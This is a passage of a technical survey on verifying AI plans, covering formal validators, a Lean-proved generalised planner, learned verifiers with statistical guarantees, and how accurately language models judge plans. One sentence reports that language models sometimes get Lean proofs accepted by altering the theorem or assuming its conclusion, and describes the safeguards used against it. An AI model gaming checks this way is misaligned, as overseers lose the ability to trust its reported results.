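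The robot must therefore start a little after time 5, and the definitions also differ on how much later. The original definition of temporal PDDL, which Maria Fox and Derek Long published in 2003, requires a minimum gap, $\epsilon$, which the user can set in VAL. If the value is too high, VAL rejects plans that are otherwise valid. Abdulaziz and Koller require only that the gap is not zero and calculate with exact fractions. Their rule is cleaner, but it accepts a plan whose success depends on a gap of a billionth of a second, which is too precise for any robot. Requiring a minimum gap can be a useful way to demand robustness, as long as the user knows that it is part of the standard.

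Abdulaziz and Koller proved that their program implements their definition. On plans for the 2014 competition, it gave the same verdicts as VAL. It was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second. They hoped to certify the unsolvability of temporal problems next, which *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses.

### Continuous change

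Some quantities change continuously while an action is running. Howey and colleagues encountered this in planning for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery and solar panels would operate so close to their limits that approximating these changes in coarse steps was not accurate enough.

Howey and Long illustrate it with a generator that must run for 100 time units. It burns one unit of fuel per time unit and starts with a full tank of 60, so someone has to refuel it on the way without letting it overflow. A spare tank holds 25 units and drains into the generator over 25 time units, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate of $2 - 0.08t$. If refuelling begins $s$ time units after the generator starts, the fuel level $t$ units later is

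$$V(t) = 60 - s + t - 0.04t^2.$$

The level peaks at $66.25 - s$ when $t = 12.5$, so the generator overflows unless $s$ is at least 6.25. A model that adds all 25 units in one jump would require waiting until $s = 25$ and reject every valid plan that refuels between those times.

VAL works with the curve itself. It solves the equations for the fuel level, turns the condition into a polynomial that must stay positive, and finds all of the polynomial's roots with a method based on Descartes' rule of signs. By December 2003, VAL could handle polynomials and simple exponential functions. It reports that it can't validate plans outside this range. Howey and Long concede that the computer's precision limits every numerical check.

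*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) describes PDDL+, a language for mixed discrete and continuous change that includes events, which happen automatically as soon as their conditions hold. Events can trigger one another, so a chain of them can carry out the steps of any computer program. The proof in *Expressive Power of PDDL+* uses this to make a plan's correct execution depend on whether a given program ever halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so no validator that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for all of PDDL+.

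Developers can restrict the language, as VAL's developers did, or replace continuous time with small steps. Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026) use steps in *PPS*. Their program simulates a plan only at multiples of a step length, delta, which the user chooses (the default is 1.0). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the simulated state at the time of the action and the goal holds at the end. Whether a plan passes can therefore depend on delta.

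The generator shows how this can go wrong. Suppose refuelling begins at $s = 6.24$, slightly too early, and a simulator calculates the level exactly but checks it only once per time unit, counting from the start of refuelling. The level is exactly 60 at $t = 12$ and $t = 13$, so the simulator accepts the plan. Between those times, the level reaches 60.01 and the generator overflows.

A simulator can also reject a valid plan. If it updates the level in steps of one time unit, using the rate at the start of each step, it overestimates the inflow. It then calculates a peak of 60.51 for the valid plan with $s = 6.25$ and rejects it. A smaller step shrinks both errors, but passing at one step length doesn't prove that the plan works in continuous time. Scala and colleagues present their tool largely as a way to debug models, and trying several step lengths is useful for that.

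### A proof for every task in a domain

A validator has to run again for every new plan. If a program writes the plans, one could instead prove that it always writes correct ones. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this for *generalised plans*, programs that take any task from a domain and return a plan for it. Earlier work had used language models to write such programs in Python, and those programs solved every test task in several domains, but this doesn't show that they solve untested tasks.

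In one of their domains, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. This looks obviously right only because of facts about the tasks, such as there being at least as many spanners as nuts.

Stein and colleagues write these facts down as *validity constraints*. An ordinary program translates the PDDL domain into Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol then writes a planning program, called *solve*, and a proof of the following theorem. For every initial state $s$ and goal $g$,

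$$\mathrm{ValidInit}(s) \wedge \mathrm{ValidGoal}(s,g) \implies \mathrm{solve}(s,g) \text{ is executable from } s \text{ and achieves } g.$$

They call a program with this property "complete", which doesn't mean the same thing as completeness for a verifier. Before attempting the proof, they run the program on six small tasks and check its plans with VAL. This check only helps with debugging, so a fault in VAL couldn't make the theorem false.

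They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains. In seven, the model produced a full proof after a few rounds of correction. In the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to write at once, so they had it sketch the proof and then prove the lemmas one at a time, which worked for five. The process took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. The model found no proof for Transport, although the program solved every task in two standard test sets and may well be correct.

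Lean's kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. Language models sometimes get Lean code accepted by changing the statement or assuming what they should prove, so Stein and colleagues must also check that the model proved the right theorem. They reject code that alters how Lean reads later lines, confirm the theorem appears exactly as specified, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch with a separate checker.

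The theorem covers infinitely many tasks, whereas a validator's verdict covers one plan for one task. But the theorem depends on the validity constraints, which a validator doesn't need. Stein and colleagues wrote these themselves, using the domain descriptions, example problems and the programs that generate test tasks. The theorem doesn't cover tasks that violate them, such as one with more nuts than spanners. If the constraints contradicted each other, no task would satisfy them and the theorem would be true of any program. The translation from PDDL into Lean must also be trusted, because Stein and colleagues argue for its correctness on paper, not in Lean.

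It therefore still makes sense to run a validator on a plan from a program that has been proved correct. The check takes a fraction of a second and can catch a bad plan for a task outside the constraints. The guarantees from the proof and the validator depend equally on the domain model.

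## What learned verifiers are and what can be guaranteed about them

A learned verifier needs no domain model. It gives a plan $p$ for a problem $x$ a score $v(x,p)$ between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold $t$:

$$\text{accept } p \iff v(x,p) \ge t.$$

Both $x$ and $p$ can be in ordinary language. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can reduce false acceptances but can also add false rejections. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the plan is correct only if somebody has checked that about 90% of plans with that score are correct.

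### Judging what nobody has written down

Suppose the parcel contains a glass vase. The plan *pick up, open door, move to B, drop* is still valid, because the only effect of "drop" in the domain model is to leave the parcel in room B. The person who wanted the parcel moved would object, although they never asked for the vase to arrive in one piece. A verifier trained on people's judgements of plans can learn to give this plan a low score without a rule about vases, if its training covered similar cases.

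Robots need a great deal of this knowledge. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter and one is metal. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) mentions plans that pour water into an upside-down glass, and notes that PDDL models often omit preconditions such as a container being empty before the robot fills it. These preconditions are easy to add to a domain model, but it is hard to think of all of them in advance.

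When correctness is a matter of taste, there may be no definition to write down. *Verify to Amplify* includes requests such as booking a conference trip, where a verifier could learn which actions a particular user finds acceptable. Whoever labelled the training examples then sets the standard of correctness. If two people disagree about a plan, the verifier's error rate depends on whose labels are used to measure it.

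### How developers build them

An *outcome reward model* learns from complete solutions labeled right or wrong, and it outputs one score for the whole solution. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step given those before it. For the plan *pick up, move to B, open door, drop*, the outcome label records only that the plan fails, while the step labels mark the second step as the first mistake. A process model can also score an unfinished plan. *Verify to Amplify* cites experiments in which training on step labels beat training on outcomes alone, but step labels require someone to find the first error in each solution.

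A plan can stop before reaching the goal even if every step is possible, as in *pick up, open door, move to B*. A process model that has learned only whether steps are possible will accept such a plan, so the step labels must also cover whether the plan makes progress and reaches the goal.

A *generative critic* is a language model prompted or further trained to write its assessment in words. A planner can use the critique to repair the plan, but *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent descriptions can mislead such critics. In the paper's example, each step of a plan looks fine on its own, but the plan produces two image files, a poster and a chart, and passes each to the tool intended for the other.

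The alternative represents a plan as a graph in which each node is a call to a software tool and each arrow links a call to one that follows or depends on it. A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, outputs a score for the whole plan, a risk for each node that the tool is wrong, and a risk for each arrow that a step is missing.

Real data rarely shows where a plan went wrong, so Hao and colleagues damaged correct plans themselves. They replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted intermediate steps or merged several steps into one, while ensuring that each tool could still accept the previous tool's output. The target score falls as the damage increases:

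$$y = e^{-c/\tau},$$

where $c$ is the total cost of the damage and $\tau$ is a constant. An undamaged plan has a target of 1. The score therefore estimates how badly damaged a plan is, which differs from the probability that it is correct.

If the score is below a threshold, a language model may make up to three changes at the riskiest places, and the system keeps the new plan only if it scores higher. With GPT-4o writing each plan in one go, this raised the share of plans that exactly matched the reference from 34.2% to 43.8% on tasks involving AI models, and from 72.8% to 78.8% on everyday tasks. These figures measure the corrected plans, not the verifier's own errors, and a workable plan that differs from the reference counts as wrong. Poor feedback can make plans worse. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that couldn't pass information between steps, another planner's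 accuracy on the AI-model tasks was 33.0%, lower than the 41.2% it reached without any correction. It is also unclear how well artificial damage represents planners' real mistakes.

VerifyLLM checks robot plans before execution and returns a repaired plan instead of a score. A language model first translates the task into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

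$$\mathsf{F}(\text{heat water}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{add tea}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{serve}),$$

where $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point". A program checks the formula's syntax. The language model then goes through the plan with a few neighbouring actions in view and decides whether to keep, move or remove each action, or to insert a missing one. In a tea-making plan, it should add the missing tea bag and delete the second "pour tea".

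The language model makes every one of these decisions, despite the logical notation. The formula above would hold even if the robot served the tea before heating the water. Removing the translation step reduced the similarity between the repaired and reference plans only from 0.183 to 0.178, on a scale where 1 means identical. Without the language model's check, it was 0.072. The check reduced ordering errors from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions only from 10.3 to 10.2. Grigorev and colleagues count ordering errors position by position, so an extra action at the start can make every later action count as an error.

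### Logical and statistical guarantees

The theorem about the verified validator is a logical guarantee that holds for every plan, including those designed to fool the program, as long as the trusted base is correct. Nobody has such a theorem for a general language model used as a judge, and taste has no formal definition that a theorem could refer to. Developers can instead test the verifier and bound how often it errs on average.

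Suppose a verifier rejects all of 3,000 incorrect test plans. If its false acceptance rate is $p$ and the plans are independent draws from one distribution, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

A verifier with a false-acceptance rate above 0.1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. That still allows about 1,000 false acceptances in a million incorrect plans. To bound the rate at one in a million, we would need to test the verifier on about three million incorrect plans and see no false acceptances.

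All 3,000 plans have to be incorrect and accurately labelled. If only 300 of them were incorrect, the bound would be about 1%. Even a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% doesn't make accepted plans reliable if the planner rarely produces a correct one.

The bound also applies only to plans drawn from the same distribution as the test plans. Suppose the verifier has never learned that the one-handed robot can't open the door while holding the parcel. If the planner that generated the test plans always opened the door before picking up the parcel, the mistake would never appear in the test. If a new planner picks up the parcel first, every plan the verifier accepts might be invalid. The same problem arises when a planner searches for plans that the verifier will accept.

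### Coverage from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's scores to produce a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Ren and colleagues apply it to robots. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five. Conformal prediction uses these confidences to decide which options to include in the set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

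To calibrate the system, Ren and colleagues collect scenarios in which they know the correct option. For each one, they compute 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high number means the model did badly. With 99 scenarios and a target of 90%, they would take the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.8, the set for a new scenario contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.2.

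This works because the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration scenarios. Its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration number. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a bad model produces large sets, so the robot constantly asks for help.

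The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and new scenarios, so an unlucky calibration set can give lower coverage. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, chosen so that the desired coverage holds for 99% of calibration sets.

Plans with several steps violate the assumption that scenarios are independent, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole mission as one data point and use the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also calibrates on the worst step, and guarantees that the set contains the complete true plan with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for missions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data.

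Coverage doesn't limit errors equally in every situation. Suppose the correct option is in the set in 90 of 100 scenarios, and the robot acts without asking in 50. All ten failures could be among those 50, which would make the robot wrong in 20% of the cases where it doesn't ask. The task-completion guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly when asked.

A developer can use the same ranking argument to set a verifier's threshold. If the developer scores 999 incorrect plans and accepts only plans that score higher than all of them, a new incorrect plan from the same distribution has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. This probability is again an average over calibration sets.

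### Learning to check plans from any source

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier, and say that their theory also applies to plans. Their verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the latest step is legitimate and "no" if it isn't. It checks a solution one step at a time and reports the first step that gets a "no" as the location of the error.

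Suppose a developer tries a finite class $H$ of candidate verifiers and keeps one that makes no mistakes on the training examples. With more candidates, it is more likely that a bad one passes by luck. To ensure with probability $1-\delta$ that the chosen verifier errs on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new solutions, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

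examples. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a single candidate requires about 3,000 examples and 1,000 candidates require about 9,900. Here an error can be a false acceptance, a false rejection or the wrong location for the first mistake.

Balcan and colleagues call this "simple" verification because it covers only solutions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. The verifier's own feedback can cause a shift away from that distribution. If the verifier marks a language model's third step as wrong, the model may change that step, and the revised solution no longer comes from the original distribution.

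A "trustable" verifier has to do more. On most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, whatever produced it. Balcan and colleagues prove that developers can learn one from the same number of training problems, $m$, under these conditions:

- new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems;
- a "gold standard reasoner" supplies every correct solution to each training problem, and there are only a few of them;
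- the set of possible steps is finite;
- one of the candidate verifiers is perfect.

When every correct plan for a task is known, a verifier can be checked in a way that covers plans from any planner. The original parcel model has nine possible steps, counting each choice of rooms separately, and two correct four-step plans, which differ in whether the robot first picks up the parcel or opens the door. A plan can first depart from these two in exactly 55 ways: seven at the first step and eight at each of the six later points. Every faulty four-step plan contains one of these departures, so a verifier that rejects all 55 can't accept a faulty four-step plan for this task, whichever planner produced it. One of the 55 is dropping the parcel in room A immediately after picking it up. The robot can take that step, but it can't then complete a correct plan within four steps, so rejecting it also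 steers the planner towards the goal.

These conditions are hard to meet. If the gold standard omits one of the two correct plans, the verifier learns to reject it. Problems may have too many correct solutions to list, especially in ordinary language, and it is difficult to confirm that a class of neural networks contains one that judges taste perfectly. If no candidate is perfect, Balcan and colleagues can guarantee only an error rate close to that of the best candidate, and the number of examples needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

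Balcan and colleagues also consider problems with many correct solutions, where the training data contains only one per problem, chosen at random. Their method keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the method never accepts a faulty solution. But the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to $|H|$ rather than to its logarithm, and they prove that for some classes no method can avoid this.

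Some classes are much easier to learn. In a river-crossing puzzle with $n$ conceivable moves, there are $2^n$ possible rules about which moves are allowed. If a cautious verifier accepts only moves it has seen in correct solutions, the number of examples it needs grows with $n$, not $2^n$.

*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and counts mistakes on any sequence of problems and solutions. When there are $N$ candidate verifiers that each reject a different single solution, a ban on false acceptances forces $N-1$ mistakes, because the learner has to reject each solution until it knows that solution is safe. If one false acceptance is allowed, the learner can accept everything until it is wrong once, and then it knows which solution to reject.

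The paper also combines the learned verifier with a weak generator. If each step has a 50% chance of being right, a 20-step solution has about a one in a million chance of being correct. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the generator can retry, it needs about 40 attempts on average, as long as every correct partial solution has at least a 50% chance of a correct next step. A learned verifier isn't perfect, so the combined system answers "I don't know" when it runs out of attempts. Its rate of wrong answers depends on how often the verifier accepts incorrect steps, while rejecting correct steps mostly leads to more "I don't know" answers.

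Training on records of a perfect verifier at work may not be enough for this. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a generator that often proposes one particular faulty step after the verifier wrongly rejects a correct one. A perfect verifier never makes that mistake, so the faulty step rarely appears in the records, and the learned verifier may accept it. The remedy is to train the verifier on the solutions that its own verdicts lead to. An expert has to label these solutions, unless the developer already has a complete list of correct solutions for each training problem.

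## How accurately language models judge plans

Most tests of language models as plan verifiers use formal domains, where VAL or a similar program supplies the right answers. A language model is not needed to check plans in these domains, but its mistakes are easy to count there. The earliest results are for GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but later studies respond to them.

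### GPT-4 judging its own plans

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random problems from Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. They prompted GPT-4 for a plan, then used a separate prompt that described the rules in English to have it judge that plan. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

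VAL then checked the last plan for each problem and found 55 valid and 45 invalid. GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 correctly, only six more than if it had accepted every plan. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. That 84% false acceptance rate is higher than one would expect for a random sample of invalid plans, because the loop usually stopped when GPT-4 accepted a plan.

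GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single prompt, 55 when it criticised its own plans and 88 when VAL checked them instead. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the gain from 40 to 55 might come from having several attempts rather than from the criticism.

The two checkers also differed in how often they flagged failures, which the share of problems solved doesn't show. When VAL checked the plans, it rejected the last plan in all 12 unsolved cases, so a user would have known not to run it. When GPT-4 was the judge, it called the plan valid in 38 of the 45 failures.

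### A fixed set of plans

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati avoided the selection problem by also testing GPT-4 on plans prepared in advance. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 judged five plans: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that stopped short of the goal, a random one and one that GPT-4 had written.

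They did the same for Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names. For example, an action might be called "succumb" and require "pain" to be true of an object. The other two domains were graph colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy if everything is rejected | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
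|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 74.9% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 76.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 69.0% | 18.55% | 15.48% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 79.4% | 0.5% | 97.09% |

GPT-4's accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was respectable only because it rejected nearly every plan and 397 of the 500 were incorrect. It also rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans. The prompt stated all the rules, and a procedure that followed them would have done equally well in both versions of Blocksworld, so GPT-4's verdicts evidently depended on the names.

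The accuracy in the Blocksworld row doesn't match the error counts. With 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections in 500 plans, accuracy would be 82.4%, not 71.8%. The error rates are probably the better guide, but they depend heavily on which plans were tested. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans, but accepted 30 of the 100 plans with an impossible action and 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself. The breakdown these counts come from gives 49 false acceptances in total, not 64, so it is only approximate. A test set full of random plans overstates how well a verifier will do on a planner's plausible mistakes.

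GPT-4 was much worse at explaining what was wrong with a plan than at rejecting it. It rejected 70 of the 100 Blocksworld plans with an impossible action, but correctly named the first such action and its unmet preconditions for only eight.

Stechly and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-4 to think step by step before answering. In Blocksworld, this reduced false acceptances to 7.6% but raised false rejections to 23.9%. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 still rejected 72.8% of the correct plans.

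### Verdicts and feedback

The same study compared ways of using a verifier to solve problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 in each planning domain.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own plans | 55% | 0% |
| VAL reports only that the plan is wrong | 60% | 10% |
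| VAL reports the first error | 87% | 8% |
| VAL reports all errors | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, checked by VAL | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, checked by VAL | 72% | 14% |

For the fresh attempts, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no feedback or record of earlier failures, until VAL accepted a plan or the attempts ran out. In Blocksworld, allowing 15 attempts raised the score from 40% to 68%. Choosing the most common of 15 answers without VAL gave only 42%. So the gain came from using VAL to reliably identify a correct plan when there was one.

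Extra attempts can't lower the score when the verifier is reliable, because the loop keeps any correct plan it finds and never stops at a wrong one. An unreliable verifier can reject correct plans and accept wrong ones. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 4% of problems on its first attempt but 0% with self-criticism, because it rejected its correct plans and had only wrong ones when the rounds ran out. In graph colouring, its score fell from 16% to 2% for the same reason.

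Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback makes "very little difference", which is true of three of their domains but not of Blocksworld. In graph colouring, for example, the three levels of feedback gave success rates of 38%, 37% and 34%, and 15 fresh attempts gave 40%. In Blocksworld, the model solved 87% of problems when told the first error and 60% when told only that its plan was wrong. The 2023 experiment showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 86% against 74%, on 50 problems.

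A simple calculation suggests why detail helped there. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve

$$1 - 0.6^{15} \approx 99.95\%$$

of the problems. The actual figure was 68%, so there must have been problems that GPT-4 got wrong almost every time. Repeating the question doesn't help much with those, while pointing out the impossible action sometimes does. In the other domains, GPT-4 apparently couldn't make use of the information.

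Later evidence also slightly favours detailed feedback. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models to reason explicitly about preconditions and effects. Extra rounds of detailed feedback improved the models' plans by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for yes-or-no feedback.

### Better models and better instructions

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) is a set of planning questions from 13 domains, and plan validation is one of its seven tasks. A model reads a sequence of actions and chooses one of four descriptions: the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an action that is impossible at that point, can be executed but does not reach the goal, or is a correct plan. Each answer is right equally often, so guessing scores 25%.

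GPT-4o scored 52.5% on validation, its worst result on any of the multiple-choice tasks, even with two worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The lowest score on any task for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was 63.08%, so it scored at least that on validation. The validation task is stricter than simply accepting or rejecting plans, because a model that recognises a bad plan is still marked wrong if it confuses an impossible action with a missed goal.

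A year later, GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on a simpler test. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) took the verification questions from PlanBench, a benchmark with plans in ordinary English, and asked only whether each plan was valid. In one method, the language model gave its own verdict. In the other, it translated the problem and plan into a formal model for NuSMV, a model checker that tests whether a system of states and transitions satisfies a logical formula.

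| Model and method | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.37% | 2.9% | 32.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, through NuSMV | 52.06% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 34.61% |
| GPT-5, direct | 99.59% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 0% |
| GPT-5, through NuSMV | 95.89% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.87% |

The error rates follow from the paper's figures for how many plans each method accepted, how many of those were valid, and how many valid plans it missed. GPT-5 ran at its "low" reasoning-effort setting.

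The accuracy figures leave out undecided cases, in which the model's translation contained a syntax error. If these cases count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV judged 89.3% of the plans correctly, and GPT-4o 34.0%.

Adding NuSMV made both language models less accurate. The program is reliable, but it checks only the formal model it receives, which a language model wrote. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

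The general recipe for the translation can also introduce errors. It turns each precondition into a guard on an update, so an impossible action may leave the state unchanged, as under Bylander's definition. It expresses success as $\mathsf{F}(\text{goal})$, which holds if the goal is true at any point, even if a later action undoes it. GPT-5's low false acceptance rate suggests that these problems rarely arose in the test, or that GPT-5 wrote stricter models than the recipe requires.

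In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report that the self-criticism loop works well after all. They mainly used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a plan, then checked and revised it for up to ten rounds, and VAL scored the last plan.

| Domain | One attempt | Self-criticism | VAL gives the feedback |
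|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, the first self-criticism score rose to 89.3% and the Mystery Blocksworld score to 37.8%. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld.

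The checking instructions were crucial. For each action, the prompt told the model to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, apply the action and write out the resulting state. These are the main steps of a validator's algorithm. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt, one after another, and measured the results on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

- With the full prompt, the loop raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%.
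- Without the domain model, it reached 74.4%.
- Without the three-step instruction as well, it reached 64.0%.
- When the prompt asked only for a check by "chain-of-thought", meaning reasoning in writing, it reached 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% of the first attempt.

This may explain much of the disagreement with Stechly and colleagues, whose step-by-step prompt told GPT-4 to think in steps but didn't list them. Their loop solved 53% of Blocksworld problems with that prompt, no better than without it. But Bohnet and colleagues also used a newer model, gave it 16 example plans instead of one and kept the problems in PDDL.

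The most common error in the DeepMind loop was still accepting an invalid plan, and the model very rarely rejected a valid one. Self-criticism with voting came within about two points of VAL on the smallest problems, but when it fails, the user may be left with an invalid plan marked as correct, whereas VAL would mark that plan as wrong.

### Longer plans and unfamiliar names

The gap between self-criticism and VAL was 6 points for problems with up to five blocks and 13 points for those with up to seven. Unlike a validator, a language model may become less reliable as plans get longer. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of tracking each action correctly, it gets through 10 actions without a mistake 99.0% of the time, but through 200 only 81.9% of the time.

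Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, study when a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can learn to check long plans from short examples. This depends on the domain model. For example, suppose the parcel task included an action for closing the door, possible only when it was open. Openings and closings would then have to alternate, so a verifier could tell whether the door was open by counting them.

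Now suppose the robot may also "close" a door that is already closed, which changes nothing. Both of these sequences contain two openings and two closings:

- *open, close, open, close* leaves the door closed;
- *open, close, close, open* leaves it open.

The verifier now has to find the last action that affected the door, which it can't do by counting. Transformers can learn to count over long inputs, but they have trouble learning to find the last relevant item when it may be arbitrarily far back.

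Sarrof and colleagues call a domain "well-formed" if every listed effect of an action changes the state. They prove that, under an idealised account of training, transformers can learn to verify plans longer than any in their training data if the domain is well-formed or its actions never make anything false. They also prove that the same account gives no such guarantee for STRIPS in general, where they expect failures. Well-formed domains are common, though. For 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition, the official problem generators produce only well-formed tasks.

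The experiments agree with the theory. Small transformers trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions were tested on plans of 101 to 200. In Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, the transformers judged the longer plans perfectly when each combination of lights had its own action. They did no better than chance on the same puzzle when one action had different effects depending on which lights were on. In a domain about putting coloured balls into bags, accuracy fell with plan length only in the version that allowed actions with no effect.

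These small transformers had to give a verdict immediately. A reasoning model can write down the state after every action, as in the DeepMind prompt, so it needs to look back only one step. The negative results therefore suggest that a model should write down these states, but they don't show that reasoning models must fail on long plans.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied how reasoning and size affect different planning skills. They gave 1,040 questions from a harder version of ACPBench to 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, none with more than 27 billion parameters. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the answers best. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's abilities and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the difficulties of a question, the chance of a correct answer is

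$$\sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \cdot \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Validating plans, deciding whether an action is possible, and working out what it changes depended mostly on the first ability, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second ability matters for questions about which states the robot can eventually reach and what must become true on the way to the goal, and it hardly improved.

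Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' stated judgements. The activations may therefore contain information that the stated judgements don't reflect, although the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on examples of this task.

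Newer results for renamed domains are more encouraging than GPT-4's 97% false rejection rate. In Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well with self-criticism as with feedback from VAL, so poor checking no longer seemed to limit it. It mostly failed to find a correct plan in the first place. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write planning programs and found that the models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the ordinary names. But this result is about writing programs, and neither study reports how often a model wrongly rejects a correct plan under new names.

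### Is checking easier than planning?

GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers made those answers worse in three of the four domains, so checking is not automatically easier than solving for a language model. Many people had expected self-criticism to work because checking a solution is computationally easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 5% of the problems and judged 87% of the proposed answers correctly, but comparing these scores is misleading because rejecting every answer would have scored 74.9%.

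Kambhampati's objection that complexity results don't apply to approximate guessing is weaker when a model carries out the checking procedure, and the DeepMind experiment shows that instructions can get a model to do this fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 points from checking its plans action by action, but almost nothing from checking them without a prescribed method. The results of Huang and colleagues are also consistent with this, since longer reasoning improved the skills needed to follow a plan step by step but not those needed to determine what is reachable.

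GPT-5 comes close to a validator's accuracy on PlanBench's questions, so GPT-4's results are out of date as evidence about current models. But 58% of the plans in that test were valid. If only 10% were valid and GPT-5 had the same error rates, about 4% of the plans it accepted would be invalid, compared with none for a correct validator.

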